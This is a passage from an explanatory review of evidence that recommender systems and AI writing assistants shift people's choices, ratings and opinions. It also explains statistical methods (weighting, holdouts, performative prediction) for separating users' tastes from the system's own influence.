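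The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first version, each participant saw the songs in random positions in a grid. In the second, participants who could see download counts saw the songs in a single column, with the most downloaded at the top, and both inequality and unpredictability were greater. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* emphasises position bias, the tendency to pick whatever is most visible. Position bias can't explain the first result, because the positions were random, so the counts had some effect on their own. The second version combined the counts with prominent placement, as most real charts do, so it can't show how much each contributed.

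In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the real popularity ranking of songs partway through an experiment with 12,207 participants, so that the least downloaded song appeared to be the most downloaded. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The very best songs recovered, however, and participants in the inverted markets downloaded fewer songs overall.

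*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* suggests why such errors might correct themselves. If enough people resist the popular option and choose the better one, their choices give others a reason to do the same, and the better option can eventually regain the lead. This requires that people can find the better option and judge it for themselves. That was fairly easy when all 48 songs were on display, but it would be much harder in a catalogue of millions where most items never appear on the screen.

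The Music Lab experiments are strong evidence that visible popularity changes what people choose, but weak evidence about taste. A participant who quite liked the top song might have liked the thirtieth just as much if they had played it. Each person could take part only once, and the researchers counted downloads but did not track whether anyone still listened to the songs a month later.

### Ratings pulled towards a prediction

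Many sites show people a prediction of how they would rate something, such as "we think you'd give this 4.5 stars". Psychologists call a number that pulls later judgements towards itself an anchor. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues studied this effect in three laboratory experiments, first reported in the *DecisionsRecSys11 Proceedings* and later in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013).

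In the first, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known comedy and rated it from 1 to 5. Most of them also saw a rating that the researchers had made up but presented as a recommender's prediction for them. The table gives each group's average rating. People who saw no prediction gave the episode an average of 3.22.

| Prediction shown | Before watching | After watching | Before watching, from a system described as unfinished |
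|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 3.48 | 3.43 | 3.08 |
| 1.5 | 2.78 | 2.88 | 2.83 |

The false prediction moved ratings by about as much when people saw it after the episode as when they saw it before. By then they had already enjoyed the episode or not, so the prediction must have affected how they remembered it or how they turned their impression into a number. When the researchers described the system as an early version still being tested, the gap between high and low predictions shrank to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant. Trust in the system therefore seems to matter, and people were not simply repeating the last number they had seen.

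The second experiment used a real collaborative filtering system. Each of 197 people watched a programme that was new to them, and some saw a prediction that the researchers had raised or lowered by 1.5 points. People shown a raised prediction gave ratings 0.40 points above the system's original prediction, and people shown a lowered one gave ratings 0.12 points below it. People who saw the original prediction gave about the same ratings as people who saw no prediction.

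In the third experiment, 61 people rated 40 jokes alongside predictions, most of which the researchers had altered by up to 1.5 points. On average, each point of alteration moved the rating by 0.35 points, roughly twice the effect in the second experiment, where each point moved ratings of television programmes by about 0.17. The correlation between the alteration and a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, so some people barely responded or even moved their ratings in the opposite direction.

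Anchoring can make a recommender's mistakes harder to see. Suppose someone would give a film 3 stars unprompted, but the system predicts 4. At the rate found for jokes, the person gives it 3.35. The recorded error is then 0.65 instead of 1, and the next round of training uses 3.35 as the person's own opinion. In simulations, *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance* found that feeding such ratings back into training makes later predictions worse.

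Changing the display can reduce the problem. According to Emory Business' *Online ratings systems shouldn't just be a numbers game*, Bockstedt and his co-authors found in later experiments that a precise number or percentage biased ratings considerably more than a graphic display such as stars or a thumbs-up.

Adomavicius and colleagues describe the result as a change in a "constructed preference", one that people form on the spot, so the rating of 3.48 may reflect as real a preference as 2.78 would have. But a preference should affect more than the rating, and the experiments show only a change in reported liking. They did not test whether people who had seen the high prediction were more willing to watch a second episode, or whether they would give the same rating a week later.

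### Acquiring a taste by consuming

People can come to like something by trying it, and a recommender influences what they try. The beer and film ratings described earlier suggest that tastes change with experience, but nobody assigned the drinkers and viewers what to consume, so something else may have caused both their experience and their change in taste.

The MovieLens experiment offers a little evidence on one way this could happen. Watching a film made people less uncertain about how much they would like similar films, but receiving a recommendation alone did not. Aridor and colleagues point out that this could create a feedback loop on the consumer's side. Someone who watches a recommended thriller knows better what to expect from other thrillers, so they may choose more of them as the safer option, even if they would have enjoyed musicals just as much. Their record would then look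 the same as if their taste for thrillers had grown.

In *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence* (2025), Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner studied what happens when people learn about an unfamiliar subject from material that an algorithm selects. SciTechDaily reports that 346 people took part online and learned to tell apart eight kinds of imaginary crystal-like aliens. Each alien had six features hidden behind grey boxes, which participants could click on.

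The algorithm was a simplified version of a recommender for online videos. It kept a running estimate of how likely each person was to look at each feature:

(1 + times the person looked at the feature) / (2 + aliens seen so far)

If someone had looked at a feature on 8 of the first 10 aliens, the algorithm estimated their probability of looking at it as 9/12, or 75%. It combined these estimates with a model of how other participants had behaved when they could choose freely, and predicted which aliens would get this person to uncover the most features. It then drew the next alien at random from the 12 highest-scoring of the 32 aliens, favouring those with higher scores. In one condition it also uncovered the features in order, starting with the ones the person looked at most.

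The algorithm was designed to get people to look at as many features as possible, much as a video site is designed to keep people watching. But people in the personalised conditions generally looked at a narrower range of features than people who studied without the algorithm, and saw a less even mix of the eight kinds. People who chose for themselves covered the kinds almost evenly, so having a choice does not by itself explain the narrowing.

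In a later test, people who had learned from personalised material often misclassified new aliens. They were confident in their mistakes, and Bahg told SciTechDaily that they were more confident when wrong than when right. The researchers compared them with people who had been required to look at every feature, so part of the difference in accuracy could come from that requirement rather than the absence of personalisation.

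Telling people about the filtering may have the opposite effect on confidence. In *When Personalization Backfires*, Zhong and Deng showed 200 people the same reviews, described either as a general summary or as content filtered to suit their preferences. People who were told the reviews were filtered were less confident in their decisions, apparently because they wondered what was missing. This is compatible with the finding of Bahg and colleagues, who changed the material itself rather than its description.

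The alien experiment measured what people learned, not what they liked. It supports a more limited claim about taste, that people who have seen a narrow selection may not explore the rest because they are too sure they know what it is like. To show that recommendations create tastes, researchers would need to randomly assign people to recommendations from one genre or another for, say, three months, then remove the recommendations and measure what people chose and how much they enjoyed it. None of the experiments on films, songs, jokes or aliens did this.

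### Writing and judging with an assistant

An assistant can also influence people by supplying the words in which they express a view. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. They gave some participants an assistant set up to suggest text arguing for one side as they wrote. Independent judges rated these participants' posts as leaning towards the assistant's side, and the participants' answers to an attitude survey afterwards leaned the same way.

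The posts may have shifted only because accepting a suggestion is easier than typing. The survey is more informative because people answered it without the assistant. But they had just argued one side in writing and might have wanted to appear consistent. A follow-up by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, found similar shifts on other subjects, such as the death penalty. Warning people about the bias did not prevent the shifts.

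Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, reproduced more of the loop in experiments with 1,401 people in total. In one, participants briefly saw a group of faces and judged whether they looked more sad or more happy on average. They had a slight bias towards "sad", which they answered about 53% of the time. An AI model trained on their answers exaggerated the bias and answered "sad" about 65% of the time. New participants who saw the model's answers began to answer "sad" more often themselves.

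The effect was larger than when participants saw other people's answers, partly because the model had exaggerated the original bias and partly because of how people regarded AI. Participants tended to underestimate how much the model had influenced them. An accurate model made their judgements more accurate, so the loop can also help people.

In this experiment, people's behaviour trained a model, and the model changed other people's behaviour. This is unusually direct evidence for the first half of the cycle and the beginning of the second. The researchers did not retrain the model on the changed answers, so the experiment can't show whether the bias would have kept growing. Judging whether a group of faces looks sad is also a matter of perception, and people can't easily check the correct answer in half a second. Their opinions of their own favourite music may be harder to change.

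### Smaller effects on political opinion

Experiments on political content have often found much smaller effects. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a YouTube-like site with real YouTube videos. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, they made the recommendations either balanced or slanted towards one side on subjects such as gun control. Even heavily slanted recommendations had limited effects on people's policy views. However, exposure was short, and the researchers note that academic experiments are not large enough to detect very small effects.

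A longer study also found little. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to give consenting Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of their usual ones for three months around the 2020 US election. The study had more than 20,000 participants on each platform. People with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms and saw different content, but the researchers found no significant effect on political polarisation.

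Two more recent experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 volunteers. After ten days, feelings towards the opposing party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer among people who saw less hostility and colder among those who saw more. This experiment moved only one kind of post, whereas the Meta experiment replaced the whole ranking, making many changes at once whose effects may have cancelled out.

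In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved some of users' opinions in a conservative direction, including views on the war in Ukraine, but did not change which party they identified with. The reverse switch had no comparable effect.

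The researchers suggest that this asymmetry arose because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they went on following them after it was switched off. If so, an experiment that turns an algorithm off and finds no change, as the Meta study did, doesn't show that the algorithm never had any influence. Part of its influence may remain in the list of accounts a person follows. The same could be true of a film watchlist or a library of saved songs.

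### Which results show changed preferences

| Experiment | Length of influence | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (Aridor and colleagues) | About six months | Choices, and beliefs slightly |
| Music Lab (Salganik and colleagues) | One session | Choices |
| False predictions (Adomavicius and colleagues) | One session | Reported liking |
| Imaginary aliens (Bahg and colleagues) | One session | Knowledge and confidence |
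| Opinionated writing assistant (Jakesch and colleagues) | One session | What people wrote, and stated opinions |
| Sad and happy faces (Glickman and Sharot) | One session | Judgements |
| YouTube-like site (Liu and colleagues) | Short-term | Little change in opinions |
| Facebook and Instagram feeds (Guess and colleagues) | Three months | Time spent and content seen, but not polarisation |
| Hostile posts on X (Piccardi and colleagues) | Ten days | Feelings towards the opposing party |
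| Algorithmic feed on X (Gauthier and colleagues) | Seven weeks | Some opinions, and whom people followed |

The length of the experiment does not explain the pattern very well. Some of the clearest effects appeared within a single session, while three months without Facebook's algorithm left polarisation about the same. Longer exposure may still matter, but its effect is harder to isolate in a long experiment because other events in people's lives also affect the results, especially during an election.

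The outcome a study measures explains more of the difference in results. Changing which of several acceptable songs a person opens is much easier than changing their opinion of gun control. Studies that count clicks will therefore tend to find a larger influence than studies that measure convictions, even if the systems are equally persuasive. Reporting effects in relative terms can widen the gap further. Recommendation made MovieLens users more than twice as likely to watch a film as exposure alone did, but they still ignored about 97% of the recommended films in that comparison.

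How much people already know or believe probably matters most. The songs, the comedy and the aliens were all chosen because participants wouldn't know them, while most adults have heard a lot about gun control. MovieLens provides some evidence for this within a single experiment, since recommendations changed beliefs only where people had been unsure. The writing experiments are a partial exception, because people already have views on social media and the death penalty. Writing an argument may influence people more than watching one, or the survey may have measured a shift that would have faded by the next day.

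Averages can also hide differences between people. Li and colleagues cite research on adolescents in which using social media went with better mood for some, worse mood for others and little difference for the rest. That research was not enough to conclude that social media caused the differences, but the experiment with jokes, which assigned predictions at random, had a similar spread of results. A platform could therefore have a small average effect on its users but a large effect on a few of them.

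There is strong evidence that recommender systems change what people choose. The evidence that they change preferences is weaker, and depends on what counts as a preference. The experiments on X come closest to showing such a change, because they measured feelings and opinions outside the feed after days or weeks of ordinary use. However, they concern politics, whereas most systems recommend things like films, products and hobbies. For those, the best evidence covers what people chose and what they said they liked at the time.

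There is even less evidence on how long these effects last. Gauthier and colleagues came close to the test proposed for the guitar learners. They switched off the algorithm for people who were used to it, and those people's opinions did not move back over seven weeks. But the participants were still following the accounts the algorithm had led them to, so its influence had not been completely removed.

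## Telling users' tastes from the system's own influence

Unlike researchers running an experiment, a company usually has only a log of what its users did, which reflects both their tastes and what the system showed them. Users can choose only from what the system shows them, and it selects those items based on an earlier prediction of their tastes. Someone who watches a lot of thrillers may love them, or the system may have shown them little else.

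A person's taste affects both what they choose today and, through their past choices, what the system shows them today. Statisticians call this confounding, when one factor affects both of the things whose connection they want to measure. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) call the resulting problem algorithmic confounding in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*.

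Krauth and colleagues give an example with two film fans. One likes drama and horror, and the other likes drama and science fiction. By chance, the system recommends a drama to both first, and both rate it highly. It therefore recommends more dramas, which they also rate highly, and it ends up treating the two as having the same taste. All their ratings are sincere, but the system never collects any for horror or science fiction.

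### Correcting for the chance of being shown

Suppose the guitar assistant has a blues lesson and a folk lesson, and 1,000 learners like them equally. For each lesson, 30% of the learners who see it open it. Because of an earlier prediction, the assistant shows the blues lesson four times as often as the folk lesson, but it chooses at random which learners see each one.

| | Blues lesson | Folk lesson |
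|---|---|---|
| Chance that a learner sees it | 80% | 20% |
| Learners who see it | 800 | 200 |
| Learners who open it | 240 | 60 |
| Weight of each opening (1 ÷ chance of seeing it) | 1.25 | 5 |
| Weighted openings | 300 | 300 |

Simply counting openings makes the blues lesson look four times as popular as the folk lesson. If developers retrain the assistant on that count, it will keep favouring blues. Inverse probability weighting corrects the count. Each learner who opened the folk lesson counts as five, to represent similar learners who never saw it. The weighted count correctly estimates that 300 of the 1,000 learners would open each lesson if everyone saw it.

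In this example, one could also just divide openings by displays, which gives 30% for both lessons. But that shortcut fails when the assistant chooses its audience. Suppose 500 of the learners have a record of playing blues, and half of them would open the blues lesson, compared with a tenth of the other 500. That again makes 300 in total. The assistant shows the lesson to 90% of the blues players and 10% of the others. Of the 500 people who see it, 225 blues players and 5 others open it, a rate of 46%. Weighting each opening by that person's own chance of seeing the lesson corrects the error:

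225 / 0.9 + 5 / 0.1 = 250 + 50 = 300

But the correction is fragile because five people now account for 50 of the 300. If the assistant had shown the lesson to only 1% of the others, about five of them would have seen it, and probably one or none would have opened it. Each opening would count as 100, so the estimate would be 350 if one person opened the lesson and 250 if no one did. If the others had no chance of seeing the lesson, weighting could not correct the estimate, because there would be no data on how they respond to it.

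The method also requires a record of what the system showed and how likely it was to show it. Chaney and colleagues advise companies to log at least what the system recommended alongside what users did.

### Simulations of repeated retraining

In a simulation, researchers set users' tastes, so they can check how a system's influence changes the record of users' behaviour. Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. In each round, every user picked one item, based partly on how much they expected to like it and partly on its place in the recommender's list. An item in tenth place got about 16% of the weight of an item in first place.

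The researchers trained some recommenders once, after 50 rounds, and retrained others in every round after the tenth. They then paired each user with the most similar other user, by the system's estimate, and measured how much their choices overlapped by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. Two people who had each chosen ten items, with five in common, would score 5/15, or 0.33. The researchers compared the results with those of an ideal recommender that used everyone's true tastes.

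When the system was trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference then faded. With repeated retraining, the difference kept growing under every method except random recommendation, without making users better off. The users who benefited least from their choices were generally those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's. Users' tastes were fixed, so the system caused all of the extra similarity, but someone with only the log could easily have concluded that tastes were converging.

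These users and items were invented. Two studies from 2026 start from records of real behaviour, though they still simulate what happens next.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulated two years of monthly retraining, using purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and listening records from 366 users of the music site Last.fm. They varied the adoption rate, the chance that a user picks from the recommender's list instead of choosing independently, from 0 to 1. Over time, individual users concentrated more on a few favourites at every adoption rate, even at zero, when nobody followed a recommendation. The researchers attribute this to the feedback loop, but at least some of it must come from how the simulated users chose for themselves. They drew 80% of their options from items that were already popular or that they had already consumed.

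Comparing results across adoption rates at the end of the two years better shows what the recommenders contributed. On the Amazon data, three of the eight recommenders more than doubled the overlap between users' purchases when adoption went from none to full. On Last.fm, the largest increase was about 15%, and one method slightly reduced the overlap. Last.fm users also spread their listening more evenly when they followed recommendations more often. A recommender's effect therefore depends heavily on the method and the catalogue.

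*Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, by Weng, Chen and colleagues (2026), includes a control condition designed to isolate the effect of retraining. The researchers took the recorded daily movements of 4,000 residents each in Boston, San Francisco and Detroit and 8,000 in Chicago. They kept the times of the trips but let a recommender choose where people ate. For each trip, it suggested up to 20 reachable places with room. In the main condition, they retrained the recommender every week for about three years on the previous four months of visits, while in the control condition they trained it only once.

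With weekly retraining, 21% to 71% of food venues had no visits from the simulated residents by the end, depending on the city and the method. Without retraining, the range was 5% to 30%. To calculate how much of the loss was due to retraining, Weng and colleagues used

(U_in − U_out) / U_in

where U_in is the share of venues without visits when the system retrains and U_out is the share when it does not. If the shares were 40% and 15%, for example, retraining would account for 25/40, or about 63%. The actual figures ranged from 55% to 75%. A café that nobody visits for four months drops out of the training data, after which the system stops recommending it, so nobody visits it again. The log would then suggest that residents dislike the café, but it contains no evidence about that either way.

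These losses are probably much larger than a real city would see. In the main simulations, residents followed the recommender on every food trip, so nobody returned to an old favourite or walked into a place because it looked nice. The venues also had other customers, whose visits stayed the same, so a venue in this group would not necessarily have closed. The comparison between retraining and training once is more informative than the size of the loss, because both conditions shared these assumptions.

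### Why past behaviour makes a poor test

Developers often test a recommender by checking how well it predicts choices people have already made. If an earlier recommender influenced those choices, the test favours methods that resemble the earlier one. Chaney and colleagues point out that MovieLens, whose public data many researchers use to compare methods, itself recommends films by collaborative filtering. Other collaborative filtering methods are therefore likely to do well on its data.

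Even a record from before the recommender existed can mislead, because it doesn't show what will happen once people start following the system. The table gives Weng and colleagues' results for Boston. The accuracy score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the place a person visited appears near the top of the list.

| What the method recommends | Accuracy on past visits | Venues without visits after retraining |
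|---|---|---|
| Places the person already visits most | 0.322 | 45.8% |
| Places that share visitors with the person's usual ones | 0.308 | 21.0% |
| Places that similar people visit | 0.271 | 61.8% |
| Places where people generally go next | 0.066 | 47.1% |

A company that looked only at accuracy would choose the first method. The second is 4% less accurate but leaves fewer than half as many venues unvisited. The first method scores well because people tend to return to familiar places, but it sends them back there on every trip. It also left residents of the four cities 15% to 21% more segregated by income than in the original records, measured by whom they shared venues with.

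### Showing some things at random

The most direct way to remove the confounding is to choose what people see at random. The system's earlier predictions then don't affect what people see, so a simple count of choices fairly measures how people respond. But a service that recommended everything at random would be nearly useless. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that replacing Netflix's recommender with a popularity ranking would reduce engagement by 12%, and random titles would presumably do worse.

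Companies can limit how much randomising worsens recommendations by randomising only a small share of what they show, or by choosing at random among items that all look suitable. The MovieLens experiment took the second approach. Users lost little, but the experiment provided no information about films far down their lists, where a mistaken prediction would do the most to hide something they might like.

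If Netflix ignored every choice that followed a recommendation and learned only from what users looked for themselves, it would discard most of its evidence, since recommendations account for about 80% of viewing. The remaining choices would still be affected by the system. In a randomised experiment on Spotify, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, found that personalised recommendations also changed the kinds of content users sought out on their own.

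Another option is to give neglected items more exposure. Weng and colleagues tested a formula that moves less visited venues up each person's list of recommendations. In Boston, it reduced the share of venues without visits by 54% to 75%, while accuracy on past visits fell by no more than 15%. With two of the recommenders, they also tried matching the share of less popular venues in each person's recommendations to the share in that person's history. This made little difference, because less popular venues were a small part of most people's histories.

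### Adjusting for the system's own predictions

Krauth and colleagues try to correct the log without showing people anything random. They note that in a recommender, past behaviour affects what people see next only through the system's own estimates of their preferences. Most researchers who study confounding have to guess at its causes, but here the company has a record of the cause, because its own system calculated it. The correction is to weight each response by

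1 / P(shown | Θ̂)

where Θ̂ stands for the estimates the system held just before it made the recommendation. This is the same weighting as in the guitar example, applied at every round of retraining.

Many systems never recommend the same item to a person twice, so the chance of showing it again is zero and the weight is undefined. The CAFL algorithm fills these gaps with responses from rounds in which the system could have shown the item. In simulations, CAFL predicted people's ratings better than the same recommender without the correction, but in most cases a recommender trained on randomly chosen items did even better.

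To fill the gaps, CAFL has to assume that a person would respond to an item the same way whenever they saw it. This rules out the possibility that earlier recommendations changed the person's taste, which is the effect one would most like to detect. Krauth and colleagues say their method can be extended to preferences that vary over time, but developers would then need a model of how preferences change. CAFL also assumes that recommending something to one user does not affect anyone else's ratings in the same round, which is doubtful on a site that shows how popular items are.

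If a system never shows an item to some group of people, CAFL has no responses to borrow. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how badly retraining can go in that situation, using an example that translates easily to lending. Suppose every applicant would repay a loan, and 90% of them belong to group A and 10% to group B. The lender starts with a slight preference for B, which is enough to make it reject everyone in A. It then sees only members of B repay, so each retraining makes membership of B look like a better sign of repayment, until the preference is as strong as the model allows. With complete data, the lender would have dropped the preference. The predictions changed nobody's behaviour in this example, so the error came entirely from missing outcomes.

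Their remedy is for developers to specify a range for how likely each applicant the lender rejected was to repay, such as 60% to 90%, and train the model to do reasonably well even if the least favourable value is true. The possible error shrinks as the range narrows or the lender accepts more people. In a simulated lending market, this method performed nearly as well as training on complete data. But it requires some outside knowledge, because a range of 0% to 100% is always correct but uninformative.

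Researchers outside a company face the added difficulty of rarely knowing what users saw. Someone who shared five posts by a politician may have seen ten and shared half of them, or seen 100 and shared one in 20. In the first case the person looks like a supporter, but in the second the politician may just have appeared constantly in their feed.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) addresses this with a model of political and news content on Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022. The model first estimates how many posts each user saw and from whom, based on how much the user had shared before, what similar users shared and how often each account posted. It then estimates how likely the user was to share a post they had seen. The model's monthly averages for sharing closely matched the real ones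 (correlation 0.86), but its averages for audience segregation matched less closely (0.61).

A good fit does not prove that the model has separated exposure from taste correctly, since a different split could produce the same number of shares. The model also assumes that users never share an account they did not share the month before. This treats a lack of past behaviour as a lack of interest, and Pisani and colleagues think it may be why their simulated audiences are more segregated than the real ones.

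### Keeping a group without recommendations

A holdout is a randomly chosen group of users who do not receive the system, or its latest version, while everyone else does. Comparing the two groups measures the combined effect of many rounds of recommendation and response, which showing users a few random items cannot do.

When Twitter began to personalise its home timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users worldwide as a control group. These users continued to see posts from the accounts they followed, with the newest first. Four years later, the group included nearly two million daily active accounts. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) compared how many people with and without personalised timelines saw posts by politicians. In Canada, personalisation increased the reach of Liberal politicians' posts by 43% and that of Conservatives'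 posts by 167%.

This is a direct measurement of a system's influence on exposure, which a log from the personalised group alone could not have provided. But the holdout was never completely separate, because its members saw posts that personalised users had chosen to share. This probably made the two groups more alike and the measured effect too small. Holdout members also encountered other kinds of algorithmic selection elsewhere on Twitter. The company used differences between the groups to improve its algorithm, so the system under test kept changing, partly because of the test. Huszár and colleagues measured only exposure, so their results don't show whether four years of personalisation had changed what people liked.

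Other holdouts measure only the effect of improving a recommender. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 8.5 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. The control group kept the recommender as it stood before the test, while the others received each improvement as Netflix released it. The improvements increased viewing by 0.37% and reduced its concentration on the most popular titles by 1.2% on a standard index.

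That result is useful to set against the simulations because it shows that a better recommender can spread people's choices out. The experiment did not measure the overall effect of Netflix's recommendations on viewing, since both groups had them throughout. The control group gives up little under this design. A holdout with no personalisation would be more informative, but its members would have a noticeably worse service for as long as it lasted.

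Holding out people who have already used a system for years does not return them to their earlier state. The X users studied by Gauthier and colleagues kept following the accounts the algorithm had led them to. Random exposure and weighting have the same problem because they measure how people respond now. If half of the guitar learners play blues because an assistant suggested it two years ago, a perfectly weighted estimate will accurately measure how much they like blues but won't show that the assistant's suggestion led them to it.

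To estimate what people would have liked without the system, a company would have to keep a random group of users off it from their first day and for years afterwards. Even then, the company would learn only about averages. If 30% of that group came to love blues and 45% of everyone else did, the system probably created some of the difference, but the company could not tell which of the blues lovers who used the system would have found the music anyway.

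## When repeated retraining settles

A company that can't separate its users' tastes from its own influence can still keep retraining. Its predictions may eventually stop changing, which looks like success. Whether they stop changing depends mainly on how strongly users' behaviour responds to them.

### The guitar calculation

Suppose the guitar assistant promotes electric guitars more heavily when it expects more learners to ask about them. With no promotion, 30% ask. Each percentage point of prediction then adds half a point:

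next share = 0.30 + 0.5 × predicted share

A prediction of 30% leads to an actual rate of 45%, as before. The retrained model then predicts 45%, which leads to a rate of 52.5%, and so on. The table also shows what happens if each percentage point of prediction adds 0.8 points to the actual rate instead of 0.5.

| Share of learners who ask | Each point adds 0.5 | Each point adds 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
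| Before any suggestions | 30% | 30% |
| Round 1 | 45% | 54% |
| Round 2 | 52.5% | 73.2% |
| Round 3 | 56.3% | 88.6% |
| Round 4 | 58.1% | 100% |
| In the end | 60% | 100% |

With 0.5, the share settles at 60%, because 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.60. Each round halves the distance to 60%, whatever the starting point. If developers had begun with a prediction of 90%, the share would have fallen to 75%, then 67.5%, and on towards 60%. With 0.8, the formula would settle at 150%, which is impossible, so the share climbs until every learner asks.

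In both cases the final prediction is exactly right, so a developer who checks only its accuracy will find nothing wrong. But 30 of the 60 learners who ask in the first case, and 70 of the 100 in the second, ask because of the suggestions. A prediction of 60% would be just as accurate if 60% of learners had wanted electric guitars all along and the suggestions had no effect.

The path to the final figure is more informative. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that when the response follows a formula like this one, two retraining steps reveal the strength of the feedback. Divide the second rise by the first:

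(0.525 − 0.45) / (0.45 − 0.30) = 0.5

The share who would have asked anyway is then 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.30. This method works only while the predictions are still changing, so a company can't use it after they settle. It also fails if something else changes learners' interest between rounds. Hardt's derivation uses exact averages, but with 100 learners per round, chance alone typically shifts the difference between two rounds by about seven points, nearly as much as the 7.5-point rise the developers are trying to measure.

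Retraining can also settle when predictions defeat themselves. In the earlier traffic example, a forecast ŷ led a share 0.9 − 0.8ŷ of drivers to take the road. Starting from a forecast of 0, retraining gives 90%, 18%, 76%, 30% and 66%, with smaller swings each time until it settles at the correct forecast of 50%. Palacio-Vera objected that a forecaster would need to know the whole response function to find the correct forecast, but here retraining finds it by trial and error. If drivers reacted more strongly, say by 1.2 points for each point of forecast, the swings would grow instead.

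### The condition for settling

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced performative prediction to machine learning and worked out the general theory in *Performative Prediction*. A model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map D gives the data that each model brings about, so D(θ) is the behaviour a company would record after releasing model θ. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ.

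Training minimises a loss, which is a penalty for wrong predictions. Repeated risk minimisation, their name for an idealised form of retraining, chooses each model by

θ_next = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ_current)

A stable point is a model that this step leaves unchanged. Whether retraining reaches one depends on three quantities:

- ε, the influence strength, is the most that the data can move for each unit that the model moves. Raising the guitar prediction by 10 points changes what 5 learners in 100 do, so ε is 0.5.
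- β measures how hard a change in the data pushes on the model. Formally, it limits how much the slope of the loss can change when an outcome changes.
- γ measures how firmly the loss holds the model in place. It is high when the loss curves steeply upwards on either side of the best model.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that if εβ/γ is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model. If two models are a distance d apart, the data they bring about differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the loss differ by at most βεd. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, the two retrained models are at most βεd/γ apart. Retraining leaves the stable point unchanged, so each round multiplies a model's distance from it by at most εβ/γ.

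For the guitar assistant, θ is the predicted share, and y is 1 for a learner who asks and 0 for one who doesn't. The squared loss (θ − y)² has slope 2(θ − y) in θ. This slope changes by 2 for each unit change in y, so β is 2. It also changes by 2 for each unit change in θ, so γ is 2. β and γ cancel, so εβ/γ is 0.5, the number in the original formula.

The second version of the assistant, with 0.8, also meets the condition, though it ends with every learner asking about electric guitars. The theorem guarantees that predictions settle but does not limit how much demand they create on the way. The theorem also gives a rate for settling. Cutting the remaining distance to a thousandth of its size takes about 10 rounds when εβ/γ is 0.5, 66 when it is 0.9 and almost 700 when it is 0.99.

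Perdomo and colleagues found that retraining can fail to settle if any one of the conditions is missing. For example, suppose θ must lie between −1 and 1, the outcome y is ε times the current θ, and the loss is y × θ, a straight line with no curvature. If the current θ is 1, then y is slightly positive and the loss is lowest at −1. Once θ is −1, y is slightly negative and the loss is lowest at 1. The model therefore jumps between the two extremes for ever, however weakly it influences the outcome.

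The theorem also assumes that developers see everyone's outcome. Valdrighi and colleagues show that when they don't, as in the earlier lending example, retraining can end up with a model arbitrarily far from the one that complete data would have produced.

### When no single model will do

Perdomo and colleagues give another example in which no stable model exists. In a traffic version, all drivers avoid a road if an app forecasts that at least half of them will use it, and all take it otherwise. If the app forecasts that all drivers will use the road, none do. Retraining changes the forecast to none, so all of them take the road, and the forecast keeps alternating between all and none forever. Grunberg and Modigliani's argument that a correct public forecast exists does not apply, because the drivers' response jumps when the forecast reaches one half.

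Such jumps are common. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of schools that offer extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. A recommender also has a cutoff where its list ends. If a page has room for ten videos, a tiny change in score can decide whether the eleventh-ranked video appears.

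If behaviour responds without jumps, a stable model usually exists even when influence is strong, but it may be very hard to find. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding one, even approximately, is PPAD-complete when εβ/γ is above 1. PPAD-complete problems always have a solution, but nobody knows a method that finds it quickly in every case. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game where no player gains by changing only their own. A fast method for either problem would give a fast method for the other.

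The difficulty begins closer to 1 when the answer has to be more precise. It remains even when the loss is a squared error and the data shift in proportion to the model. Anagnostides and colleagues also proved, without assuming any unproved conjecture, that the number of retraining rounds can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. The guitar assistant has only one number to set, so its developers could try every percentage. The proofs concern the worst case, and a real recommender may be much easier to stabilise.

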